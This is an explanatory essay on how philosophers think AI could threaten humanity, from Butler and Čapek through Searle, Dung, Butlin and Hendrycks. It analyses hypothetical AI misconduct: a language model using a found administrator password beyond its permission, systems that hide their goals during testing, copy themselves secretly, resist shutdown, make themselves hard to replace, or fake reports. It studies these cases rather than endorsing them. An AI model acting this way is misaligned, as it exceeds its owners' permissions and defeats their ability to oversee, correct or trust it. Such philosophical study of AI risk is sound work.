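# Machine revolt or gradual loss of control: how philosophers think AI could threaten humanity

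## Machine revolt, takeover and loss of control: the terms of the debate

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that artificial intelligence (AI) could destroy humanity or take away people's control over its future. They disagree about how this would happen. Some expect a sudden takeover by AI systems that pursue their own goals. Others expect people to lose control gradually as they hand over work and decisions, without any machine intending this. Still others see the danger in the people who use AI and rely on it. There is an underlying disagreement about whether a computer program can want something and act on that want against the people who run it, and about what would have to be true of the program for this description to be right.

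### The vocabulary

Writers on the subject usually describe the stakes as an *existential catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, follows the philosopher Toby Ord in tying the definition to humanity, and notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's wider definition covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. A planet of thriving machines and no people is a catastrophe under Ord's definition but might not be under Bostrom's.

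*Disempowerment* is humanity's loss of the ability to shape its own future. People could survive it and even live comfortably. Whether a comfortable but permanent disempowerment is also an existential catastrophe depends on whether one counts self-government as part of humanity's potential.

An *agent*, in the minimal sense, is a system that represents its surroundings, has goals, and acts to achieve them. How much more agency requires is disputed. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants as a means to something else. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe an AI system whose final goal is to prove theorems. The system would not value money for its own sake, but it would have a reason to acquire some because money buys research assistants and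 computers. *Instrumental convergence* is the general claim that some means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals, so many agents are likely to seek them. The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, high intelligence does not guarantee that a system will be decent. Bostrom's argument for a sudden takeover draws on both claims.

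A system is *misaligned* if it has or acts on goals that the people responsible for it did not intend or would not want. In a harmless example from the survey by Bales and colleagues, designers wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for scoring points, and it learned to steer its boat in circles, collecting points, instead of winning the race. To threaten humanity, a misaligned system would also need a lot of power, which is why much of the debate concerns *superintelligence*, an AI system that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks.

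*Takeover* means that AI systems seize power over humanity, whatever their motive. *Revolt* is narrower. It means that machines, pursuing their own interests, turn against the people who direct them. A theorem prover that seized the world's computers to prove more theorems would carry out a takeover, but calling this a revolt would be odd, since the system would have no grievance and no concern beyond the task its designers gave it. *Gradual disempowerment* means that people lose power step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, without AI systems coordinating to seek power.

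### From Butler to Good

The idea of a gradual loss of control is older than the idea of a machine revolt. Samuel Butler, who later wrote the satirical novel *Erewhon*, published *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius in June 1863, in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He describes machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever, in which selection for usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. He argues that people are breeding their own successors by giving machines more power every day and adding the self-regulating devices that "will be to them what intellect has been to the human race". He predicts that man will eventually be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

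Butler's machines have no ambition, jealousy or avarice. They will treat people kindly, he reasons, because they will need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. They gain control only through human dependence. The war in Butler's letter to The Press is one he urges on his readers, a "war to the death" against every machine. If people cannot wage it, he adds, their servitude has already begun. Butler half concedes a weakness in his promise of kindness when he says that machines may one day reproduce without help, since people have an interest in making them do so. The machines would then no longer need people, and he gives no other reason why they should go on treating people well.

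The idea of machines that rebel came from the theatre, in a play about artificial workers that Karel Čapek wrote in Czech in 1920. In the English version, *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), an island factory makes robots out of synthetic living matter, leaving out every human feature that does not contribute to work. One robot replaces two and a half workmen and costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, food included. The business manager expects factories that do not buy robots to go out of business. When the architect Alquist objects that all the world's workers will be unemployed, the general manager agrees, and looks forward to an age in which people live only to perfect themselves. The robots in the first act have no desires, and one of them says yes when asked whether she would let herself be cut to pieces.

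The revolt comes ten years later. According to the synopsis printed with the play, the factory's head of physiology has secretly changed the formula because the manager's wife wanted the robots to be more like human beings. He has altered only a few hundred, but these are enough to lead the revolt. It succeeds easily, since robots have long served as soldiers and far outnumber people, and the robots kill everyone except Alquist, whom they spare because he is a worker. The catastrophe requires both a motive, which a few robots acquire late and through human tampering, and the means to act on it, which people had given robots over many years when no robot wanted anything. Čapek thought that critics paid too much attention to the robots. In a reply to them, which a Seton Hill University page titled *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* reproduces in part, he wrote that he was "much more interested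 in men than in Robots".

The mathematician Alan Turing moved the subject from satire and drama to actual computers, though he kept some of the satire. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes two radio talks Turing gave in 1951. In one, he supposes that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so at some stage people should expect them "to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*. In the other, he remarks that even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at the right moments, humans would feel greatly humbled as a species.

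In Turing's account, machines displace people, apparently just by being more intelligent. He mentions no motive and no misunderstood instruction. It is uncertain how seriously he meant this. The philosopher Jack Copeland called the passages "comic-strip stuff". Diane Proudfoot reads them as gentle mockery that is partly serious, while Gonçalves reads them as satire of intellectuals who guarded their rank, written by a man who did believe such machines were possible. On any of these readings, Turing offers a prediction rather than an argument, so later writers who cite him as early support for the idea of AI takeover should not rely on him heavily.

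Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned that machines could cause harm by following people's instructions, without any rebellion. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts from checkers programs that learned from past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, could beat the people who had programmed them. The maker of such a program already lacks full control over it, since he cannot foresee its moves. If it also works faster than he can follow, he may understand what it is doing only after it has finished. A factory owner who programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible may go bankrupt with unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns strategy from war games, with rules of victory that do not match what the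 country actually wants, may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concludes that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

Wiener has another worry, which is in tension with the first. People want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and he thinks that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He imagines the clever Greek slave who must often have dominated the actions of a duller Roman master. The problem here is that the slave has a mind of his own, not that an order was badly worded. Wiener uses both ideas to bring Butler's prediction nearer and does not separate them, but they call for different precautions. More careful instructions would save the owner of the bottle factory but would do little for the Roman master.

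In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the mathematician Irving John Good (1959) reasons that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, setting off an "explosion" of progress. People would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. Whether this led to utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled matters, so it would be important to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good's view is mainly like Wiener's, since the outcome depends on the purpose people give the machines. But it also resembles Butler's, because people have already given up the work by the time that purpose matters most.

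### How fast, and whether any machine means it

This history raises two questions that people often treat as one: how fast humanity loses control, and whether any machine aims to take it. Much of the literature pairs sudden loss of control with deliberate takeover, and gradual loss with unintended effects. Kasirzadeh, for example, defines *decisive risk* as the possibility of an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event, and *accumulative risk* as the possibility that smaller AI-caused disruptions weaken society until a trigger brings unrecoverable collapse. Her definitions concern pace and build-up, but her standard illustration of decisive risk is a superintelligence pursuing a goal.

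The speed of a loss of control is how long it takes to go from the time when people could still reverse it to the time when they no longer can. This is different from how long people have known about it. Wiener's factory owner, for example, had half a year to act and lacked only the information. A machine aims at control if control is among its goals, even if only as a means to another goal. It need not hate people or wish to rule them. Control can be lost quickly or slowly, whether or not a machine aims at it.

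| | Control goes within hours or days | Control goes over years or decades |
|---|---|---|
| **Some machine aims at taking control** | A sudden coup | A patient plot |
| **No machine aims at taking control** | A sudden cascade of failures | A slow drift |

This grid is this report's own way of organizing the debate, and none of the writers above proposed it. One example per box is enough to show that no box is empty.

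- **Sudden coup:** An AI system that manages a great power's military communications has a goal that its operators would block if they knew of it. In one night it locks the commanders out and turns the weapons on anyone who tries to switch it off.
- **Patient plot:** A system with the same kind of goal behaves impeccably for fifteen years, while governments and banks install more and more copies of it. It makes its demands only when nobody can run a country without it.
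- **Sudden cascade:** Separate systems run the electricity grid, the financial markets and the missile warnings, each doing its own job. One false reading sets off automatic responses in the others, and within an hour a nuclear exchange has begun that no person ordered and no machine sought.
- **Slow drift:** Firms, ministries and newspapers replace their staff one post at a time, because the software is cheaper and better. Two generations later people still vote, but nobody who matters to the running of anything needs their consent or their labour.

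Butler's letter describes a slow drift. Čapek's play begins with one and ends with a coup, so a single history can pass through more than one box. Good's explosion suggests the left-hand column but could fit more than one row. The grid takes account of machines' aims but not people's. If a general seized power with obedient drones, his coup would land in the bottom row beside accidents, because the drones have no aims of their own. Bales and colleagues similarly set aside misuse and human error to concentrate on risks intrinsic to certain AI systems. Anyone who thinks that people are the main danger will rightly find the grid incomplete.

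Keeping the questions apart prevents us from treating the speed of a slow change or a sudden collapse as proof of whether an AI plotted it. The two rows also have different warning signs. Those for the top row are concealment and attempts to avoid shutdown, while those for the bottom row are dependence on AI, tight connections between systems, and the loss of people who could take over the work.

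Whether a machine aimed at control depends on what one takes machine agency to be, so dates and events cannot settle it as they can settle, at least after the fact, how quickly control was lost. Suppose that, before the system in the patient plot makes its demands, engineers discover that it has been secretly placing copies of itself in one ministry after another. On the minimal definition of an agent, the system aimed at control if it represents its situation and acts to bring about its own control. If agency requires consciousness, interests or the ability to reflect on one's goals, the same conduct may be an elaborate malfunction, and the case moves down a row although nothing about the machine has changed.

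Bales and colleagues hold that the argument about power-seeking AI requires systems to have goals, but not consciousness or humanlike beliefs and desires. They also say that the assumption of goals deserves more scrutiny, and cite Eric Drexler's view that people can build advanced AI without goals in the relevant sense. The idea of a revolt assumes more, since a revolt needs a machine with interests of its own. The difference matters in practice, because engineers who block one route to the ministries can expect an agent that wants control to look for another. Blocking the route may be enough if the copying was only a fault.

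## What makes a machine an agent

Two examples help explain the disagreement about what counts as an agent. The first is a chess program that became stronger than any person by playing millions of games against itself. The second is a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to continue a text piece by piece. Its owners have connected it to their company's computers so that it can run commands and read the results. They tell it to move the customer records to a new server before midnight, and go home. At ten o'clock the model can't copy one folder because it lacks permission. It searches the disk, finds an administrator's password in an old file, uses it to log in, and finishes at half past eleven. Nobody told it to use the password, and the owners would have forbidden this if they had thought of it.

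Engineers call systems of the second kind agents. This technical use of the word leaves open whether the program wanted to finish the job or chose to use the password.

### Searle's denial

In an October 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle wrote that superintelligent computers would have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, reproduces the review's central passages.

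Searle's denial rests on an argument he published in 1980, known as the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters and passes back whatever characters the book prescribes. His answers convince the people outside that he understands Chinese, but he doesn't. Searle thinks a computer is in the same position, since it handles symbols by their form and has no access to what they mean. He concludes that running the right program is not enough for thinking. He still accepts that machines can think, since he regards the brain as a machine, and he allows that an artificial device with the brain's causal powers could think too.

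In the review he applies this to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. To play chess, Kasparov has to be conscious that he is playing, that he opened with a certain move, and that a knight threatens his queen. Deep Blue is conscious of nothing, so in Searle's view it did not literally play chess. By the same reasoning, the self-taught chess program would not literally have played chess either, and the language model would have made no decision about the password. People built the model to behave as if it had a psychology.

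His case against Bostrom then runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence that set out to destroy humanity would need a real motive for doing so.
2. Nothing has real motives unless it is conscious.
3. Running a program does not make a computer conscious.
4. So no computer will set out to destroy humanity because of the program it runs.

Searle infers that there is no real danger of computers rising up and killing people "all by themselves." He can easily imagine a conscious person programming robots to kill, but then the motive would belong to the programmer.

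Philosophers have argued about the second and third steps for decades. Some hold that the man, the book and the room together understand Chinese even though the man does not. This dispute matters less here than it seems to, because the weakest step in the argument is the one from "no real motive" to "no real danger".

### Whether danger requires experience

Searle says that for many purposes appropriate behaviour is enough, so it doesn't matter whether a computer that can fly airplanes, drive cars and win at chess is conscious. He makes an exception for malice, which he thinks has to be real to be worth fearing. Hibbard (2014) disagrees in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, arguing that the danger lies in what the machine does. A self-driving car can already kill a pedestrian without being conscious.

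Bostrom had anticipated the objection. As MIRI points out, his definition of superintelligence takes no position on consciousness, and a footnote adds that whether a machine could have "true intentionality" (thoughts that are really about something) seems irrelevant to his concerns, though he thinks it could.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains how a machine that is good at choosing actions that score highly on some measure could cause harm without malice. If its objective mentions only some of the features of the world that it can influence, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, because even a slight gain on the objective outweighs any harm that the objective does not count. The records case is a small example. The instruction mentioned the records and the deadline but not the secrecy of passwords, so a system that attended only to the instruction had no reason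 to keep the passwords secret.

The mathematician Häggström, in *Does the ‘Chinese room’ argument preclude a robot uprising?*, argues against Searle from Searle's own concession that a program could in principle duplicate the complete outward behaviour of a human brain. Such a duplicate would contain structures that function as beliefs and desires, even if it felt nothing. Häggström calls them z-beliefs and z-desires, with "z" for zombie, the philosophical term for a being that behaves like a person but has no experience. A human can form the desire to wipe out humanity, so Searle must either accept that the duplicate can form the corresponding z-desire and act on it, or withdraw his concession.

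Häggström gives a chess example for readers who find brain duplicates far-fetched. A program that tunes itself by playing fast games against its own variants may come to rate positions higher when both its rooks are on the c-file, although no programmer told it to. It will then tend to move its rooks there. Calling this preference a mere z-desire doesn't help an opponent who is losing to the program. A superintelligent machine built to make paperclips, Bostrom's best-known example, might similarly form a z-desire to remove the people who would interfere.

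This reply to Searle succeeds in showing that a lack of consciousness would not prevent a machine from pursuing a harmful goal, but it does not show that any machine is likely to acquire one. The chess program's z-desires are all about positions on a board. To have a z-desire about humanity, a machine would need to represent people and be able to act on them. Häggström asks the sceptic why a superintelligence would be unable to make that step, but he does not meet his own burden of showing that one is likely to.

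In MIRI's example from finance, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in forty-five minutes in 2012 and lost the firm $440 million. This shows that unconscious software can do serious damage, but the code was hardly pursuing a goal, and nothing suggests that it would have resisted an engineer who switched it off. Deep Blue is better evidence that software can pursue a goal against resistance. It met every attempt to stop it from winning with a countermove, and if Searle is right about it, it did so without experience. Together the two cases defeat Searle's inference, because neither the harm nor the persistence seems to have required consciousness.

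Another way to defend a link between consciousness and danger is to argue that a system may have to be conscious before it can plan, model itself and understand other minds well enough to threaten a whole society. Unconscious machines would then be harmless because they would be incompetent. MIRI concedes that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. But Searle can hardly use this defence after granting that a program might match all of a person's outward behaviour. Others would have little reason to feel reassured either, since engineers who kept improving their systems might create consciousness unintentionally.

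Consciousness would change how people ought to treat the machine. MIRI compares it to a bear. A hiker does not need to know whether a bear has experiences to predict what it will do, though the answer affects how hikers should treat it.

### Floridi and Dennett

If experience is not what makes a machine dangerous, some other feature must distinguish a machine that pursues something from one that merely has effects. Luciano Floridi, whose book *The 4th Revolution* Searle attacked in the same review, describes AI as agency without intelligence, meaning that a system can act successfully in the world without understanding anything. In his reply to Searle, printed in The New York Review of Books, he calls the review "astonishingly shallow and misguided" and says that since Turing, people are no longer at the centre of the world of information, which they share with smart technologies.

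On Floridi's view, the chess program really beats its opponent and the language model really breaks into the folder, without understanding what they are doing. Machines can therefore cause harm by their own actions, even though they are incapable of malice. But the phrase "agency without intelligence" gives no test for agency, since a landslide also acts on the world without intelligence.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett proposes that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as a rational being that has them is a reliable way to predict its behaviour. Nobody could work out the chess program's next move from the currents in its circuits, but anyone who knows chess can assume that it wants to win and sees the board, and so expect it to take an undefended queen. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out in *Understanding Artificial Agency* that the same strategy is useless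 for a pocket calculator, because there is no state that a calculator keeps seeking out or restoring. The same is true of the landslide. The pattern in a system's behaviour is there whether or not anyone notices it, so whether the system has goals is not a matter of taste.

The language model has a goal by Dennett's test, and a machine with the wrong goal can be a threat in the ordinary sense. It is harder to say which goal the model has. It may aim to finish the job by any means available, to finish it unless someone has forbidden the particular step, or to leave behind a report that its owners will rate highly. All three goals fit what happened between ten and half past eleven. They would lead to different behaviour if finishing required locking the owners out, or if a faked report would have satisfied them. Only the third goal favours faking the report. Owners who have written down every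 rule they can think of are clearly in danger only if the model has the first goal.

Prediction from behaviour can also fail when a system hides its goals. In the example of a patient plot, a system behaved impeccably for fifteen years before it made its demands, and until then observers would have had every reason to think it loyal. A follower of Dennett can reply that a good attribution must also predict what the system would do in situations that have not yet arisen, and that the observers should have tested more of them. More testing is sound advice, but a plotter that could recognize a test would behave well in it too, so it would help to know how a system came to act as it does.

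### Agency that comes from learning

The philosopher Patrick Butlin makes that history part of the definition in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). He begins with Fred Dretske's theory that actions come from a certain kind of learning. For example, a bird's visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, finds them palatable, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. According to Dretske, the pecking is now an action because the state causes it, and does so partly because the state indicates red pellets.

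Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to give the label "panda" when its network was in a state associated with pictures of pandas. It meets the conditions, yet it does not pursue anything. Engineers trained it by *supervised learning*, in which they showed it a picture, compared its answer with the correct label and adjusted the network. Its answer to one picture did not affect which picture came next.

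In *reinforcement learning* the system's outputs change its situation, and it receives a numerical reward instead of the right answer. It therefore has to learn which actions lead to places where rewards are available. Butlin explains how with an algorithm called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward it can expect in the long run if it takes action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it corrects that estimate in the direction of an error term:

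error = *R* + γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward it has just received, *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards.

In a simple video game, a player can either pick up a coin worth 1 point, which ends the round, or fetch a key worth nothing and use it to open a door worth 10 points, which also ends the round. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the system corrects each estimate by half the error. The first time it happens to open the door, the error is 10, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 5. The next time it fetches the key, it gets no points, but the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so its estimate for fetching the key rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never go above 1, so from then on the system prefers the key, even though the key earns no points itself and is useful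 only for opening the door.

Butlin considers a system an agent if it has learned to produce its outputs selectively, through a process sensitive to their instrumental value, meaning what they make possible later. The self-taught chess program qualifies, but Deep Blue probably does not, because it mainly searched through moves using rules and values supplied by its engineers, and Butlin denies that planning with a ready-made model is enough. A language model that has learned only to predict the next word does not qualify either, because its predictions in training did not affect what it read next.

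Developers often go on to train language models with reinforcement learning. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, treats that method as the basis of agency in artificial systems. On this view, whether the model that moved the records was an agent depends on how it was trained. If its developers rewarded it for completing long tasks on computers, it could have learned that passwords, like the key in the game, are worth having. It would still count as an agent if they had stopped its learning before selling it, because its outputs would still come from the right kind of process.

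A system's training history helps predict what it may do in a new situation, but is a poor way to define a threat. Butlin considers a system trained by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement learner does, and denies that the copy is an agent. But if the copy is accurate, it will take the password whenever the original would, and the company is no better off. The copy is safer only to the extent that it behaves differently from the original in situations its training examples don't cover.

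*Agency as a functional kind* (2026), an article in *Mind & Language*, proposes a different essential property, the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, or to work out what would happen if one did something. This seems to reverse some of Butlin's verdicts. Deep Blue compared the results of moves it never made, so it would be an agent. The simple learner in the game with the key would not be one, since it stores a value for each action but has no model of where the action leads. The language model might be an agent, depending on whether it considered what would happen if it waited until morning. In forecasting danger, this ability matters at least as much as a history of learning, because a system that can foresee how people will respond can prepare for it.

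### Agency by degrees

These conflicts look less serious if agency is not a single property. Dung proposes five dimensions. *Goal-directedness* means pursuing certain states even when something interferes. *Autonomy* is the ability to start acting without a prompt and to rely more on what one has learned than on what a designer built in. *Efficacy* is the ability to affect the world without help. *Planning* covers long-term plans and a learned understanding of what will be useful later. *Intentionality* means acting for reasons, which for Dung involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them. None of the definitions mentions consciousness, though Dung leaves open whether a being without it could score highly on all five.

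Dung himself lists chess engines as minimally goal-directed. The rest of the table applies his definitions to the two examples.

| Dimension | Self-taught chess program | Language model moving the records |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Present: it works towards a win against opposition | Present: it returns to the task after a refusal |
| Autonomy | Mixed: it taught itself to play, but moves only when someone starts a game | Mixed: it needs an instruction, then works unattended for hours |
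| Efficacy | Low: it changes only a virtual board | Substantial: it changes real files with no person in between |
| Planning | Deep, within one game | Moderate, across many kinds of obstacle |
| Intentionality | None apparent | Disputed: it can write out reasons, which may or may not be what moves it |

The program that plans better is less dangerous because it can't act outside a game. Dung's account captures this difference better than a simple yes or no about whether something is an agent. When he wrote it, he judged that language models without added tools lacked autonomy and efficacy, since they waited for a prompt and then only produced text for someone to read. Connecting such a model to a company's computers raises its efficacy without changing the model itself.

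Dung tentatively applies his dimensions of agency to existential risk. A system without goals would not systematically gather power. People would have a chance to stop a system that depends on them to start it and carry out its proposals. Disempowering humanity would require long-term planning. He is unsure how intentionality affects the risk. A machine that can revise its goals may be harder to predict, but some philosophers think it would be less likely to cling to a monstrous goal. In his view, low scores on these dimensions do not guarantee safety. A system that can only talk might deceive people into acting for it or find ways to become more autonomous, and people might use it to kill others.

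### The agent as a maximizer of expected utility

Arguments about future AI often replace all this detail with a simple model from economics and decision theory. An agent assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and a probability to each outcome given each action. It then chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*outcome* | *a*) × U(*outcome*)

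For a chess program, a win could count as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A sharp move with a 60% chance of winning and a 10% chance of a draw has an expected utility of 0.65. A quieter move with a 40% chance of winning and a 55% chance of a draw has 0.675, so the program plays the quiet move.

The same formula fits the language model. Suppose a finished job has a utility of 1 and an unfinished one has a utility of 0. Suppose also that waiting for permission gives the model a 30% chance of finishing by midnight, while using the password gives it a 95% chance. The model uses the password, because the expected utility is 0.95 rather than 0.3. If a job finished by breaking in had a utility of only 0.2, using the password would have an expected utility of 0.19, and the model would wait. The calculation is equally rational in both cases. Whether the maximizer is a threat depends on its utilities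 and on what it can do.

The usual argument that a future AI would fit this model is that other agents could exploit it if it did not. Imagine a machine that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a cent for any swap it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers C for A and a cent, then B for C and a cent, then A for B and a cent. The machine has A again but is three cents poorer, and the trader can repeat the trades. Consistent preferences would have protected it. The argument generalizes from such cases: capable systems will not let others exploit them, only expected-utility maximizers are safe from exploitation, and so capable systems will behave like expected-utility maximizers.

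Bales (2023) argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that this reasoning fails. According to Harris's summary of the paper, Bales rejects three claims that would make AI behaviour easy to predict: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what an expected-utility maximizer will do.

There are reasons to doubt each claim, even without the technical literature. Protecting a system against every conceivable trader takes effort, which is wasted if the system will never encounter one. For example, a chess program with inconsistent preferences about apples would not lose any games because of them.

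The second claim does not account for a machine that cannot compare some of its options. Suppose that it prefers a finished job with a full log to a finished job without one, but cannot rank either against leaving the records untouched. No utility function describes these preferences, because it would have to give "untouched" the same value as each finished job, and the machine does not value the two jobs equally. A trader could try to lead the machine from the job with a log to "untouched", and from there to the job without a log. The machine can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. That rule protects it from this trick without making it a maximizer. In their survey of catastrophic risk, Bales and colleagues likewise say that simple versions of the argument make the step from resisting manipulation to maximizing expected utility look easier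 than it is.

The third claim is doubtful because any behaviour can be described as maximizing some utility function. A robot that turns in circles all day, for example, maximizes the utility of turning in circles. We therefore learn almost nothing from the fact that a machine is a maximizer unless we also know what it values, and we can't learn that from a trader's tricks.

So the exploitation argument does not show that advanced AI will relentlessly pursue a single goal, but its failure is not evidence that advanced AI will be harmless. People violate expected-utility theory all the time and can still plan and carry out coups. Bales and colleagues also report a less abstract reason to expect AI to have goals, from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Systems that pursue goals are good at complicated tasks, so developers who want such tasks done may build them on purpose, and training for those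 tasks may produce them even if nobody intends it. This could happen even if the machine were not perfectly consistent.

### What each threat needs from the machine

A revolt requires the most of a machine, which must have interests, so that things can go well or badly for it, and must act on its own behalf. Minimal goals do not give it such interests, because, as Dung notes, they do not ensure that anything matters to the system. Some philosophers think that these interests require consciousness, and others that reflecting on one's aims and endorsing them might be enough. If consciousness is required, and Searle is right that running a program is not sufficient for it, no computer will revolt merely because of the program it runs. But machines with no grievance might still be as deadly as the robots in Čapek's play. They might refuse orders, seize weapons and kill their owners, perhaps because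 competition between systems had favoured those that preserved themselves.

A takeover by a misaligned system requires stable goals, planning and efficacy. It does not require interests, experience or perfectly consistent preferences. The chess program has a goal that never changes but concerns nothing outside the game. The language model can affect the world, but its goal may last only as long as the job. If its owners told it the next day to delete the records, it would do that instead. Such a system is unlikely to carry out a fifteen-year plot, and some philosophers go further and argue that language agents are safer in general. The model would be more worrying if it carried a single disposition from job to job, such as a habit of acquiring more access than each job requires. Observers would have to compare its behavior across many unrelated tasks to find such a disposition, because tests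 for consciousness would not reveal it.

When people use AI to harm others, they supply the motive, and the machine only has to be effective. Searle's killer robots are an example, so his argument does not rule out the danger they pose.

People could gradually lose control to software that has no agency, if it does enough of their work that they stop doing it themselves. Searle asked who cares whether a computer is conscious if it can fly the plane, and a firm or ministry could reason the same way when deciding whether to replace its staff.

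## Revolt by machines with interests of their own

A revolt needs machines whose own interests set them against the people who direct them, and people have no obvious reason to build such machines. A firm that buys a bookkeeping program, for example, wants its accounts done and has no use for a program that minds being replaced. In the play *R.U.R.*, the robots rebel because a scientist tampered with them. The main present-day proposal is that competition could produce rebellious machines without any tampering, much as natural selection produced animals that fight for their lives.

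### Whether competition would breed selfish machines

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues as follows:

1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI.
2. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. It produces altruism only in special circumstances, which would not hold between AI and people.
3. So the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

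Hendrycks bases the first premise on three conditions formulated by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since firms adapt them to different jobs, build new versions out of old ones and copy whatever sells. But web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example of evolution outside biology, also meet them, and nobody expects browsers to revolt. The conditions show only that some traits will spread, so Hendrycks needs the second premise to establish which ones.

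Hendrycks expects harmful traits to be among them. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will do better whenever a crime would help it and go unnoticed. An owner is also more likely to switch off an agent that is easy to shut down than one that is tightly integrated into the daily business. Neither agent has to want anything for this to happen. Hendrycks compares the agents to male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males. A gene for kindness to all cubs would not last, because the lions that kill these cubs have more offspring.

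Hendrycks argues that the things that sustain cooperation among people, who are also products of natural selection, would not protect them from advanced AI. People return favours when they expect to need each other again, but AIs far more capable than people would have about as much reason to cooperate with them as people have to cooperate with ravens. Animals help their relatives, but people are more closely related to cows than to any machine. Very intelligent AIs might become more moral, but this would keep people safe only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for people, and the AIs act on them. Hendrycks thinks it would be folly to bet humanity's future on all three being true.

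In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. Yet many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions cover both blind selection, where nobody chooses and animals that look after themselves are usually favoured, and breeding, where the result depends on what the breeders want. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of showing that AI will undergo selection in this broad sense, then drawing a conclusion that follows only for blind selection.

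Hendrycks had considered this distinction and rejected it. He argues that developers who face competition select whatever traits keep them in business, even if they would ideally like others, and that a developer who breeds out selfishness may lose to one who doesn't. Boudry and Friederich reply that other dangerous technologies have become safer despite competition. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Nuclear power also became safer, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

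The comparison with airlines is less reassuring when the harm falls on outsiders. Passengers do not want to crash, but a firm might welcome an agent that cheats other people on its behalf, and competition could well favour such an agent, though it would not be rebelling against the firm. Boudry and Friederich note that fighting dogs are domesticated too, in the sense that people control their breeding. An owner may want a vicious dog, but he has good reason to get rid of one that attacks him. Competition between firms therefore explains why machines might harm outsiders better than it explains why they might turn on their owners.

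Disloyalty could spread if owners failed to notice it. Suppose that 1% of the AI agents in use make themselves hard to replace, for instance by storing their records in a form that other programs can't read, and that as a result they get 10% more copies per generation than other agents. After 49 generations they are in the majority. But if engineers find and scrap 15% of them in every generation, their numbers relative to the others change by a factor of 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935 each time, so their share shrinks. Any removal rate above about 9% per generation has the same effect. The dispute depends on such rates, but neither paper estimates them.

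Hendrycks expects developers to detect selfishness poorly because they reward agents that appear useful, and an agent that understands how its makers choose can behave well while they are choosing. Boudry and Friederich reply that this threatens to make the argument circular, since an agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. For natural selection to be the explanation, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers ever managing to select against it. They are right that a single clever deceiver is not an example of evolution, but a gradual build-up can begin without deceit, as it did in the example with an odd way of storing records.

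The two sides agree that AI systems would be like domestic animals gone feral if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich think such systems might come to seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an essay in Quillette, Boudry finds it strange that people who worry about AI neglect evolution, a proven source of selfish creatures, and rely instead on instrumental convergence. He thinks that idea rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are connected.

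Even feral machines might lack the interests that a revolt requires. Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads an agent's own information, often at the expense of others. He applies it even to a program that takes people's jobs with no idea what a person is. Boudry and Friederich reserve the word for agents that value their own continued existence unconditionally, whatever their designers want, which is closer to what a rebel would need. Evolution gave animals a stake in their own lives, but selecting software for the same behaviour might not give it one.

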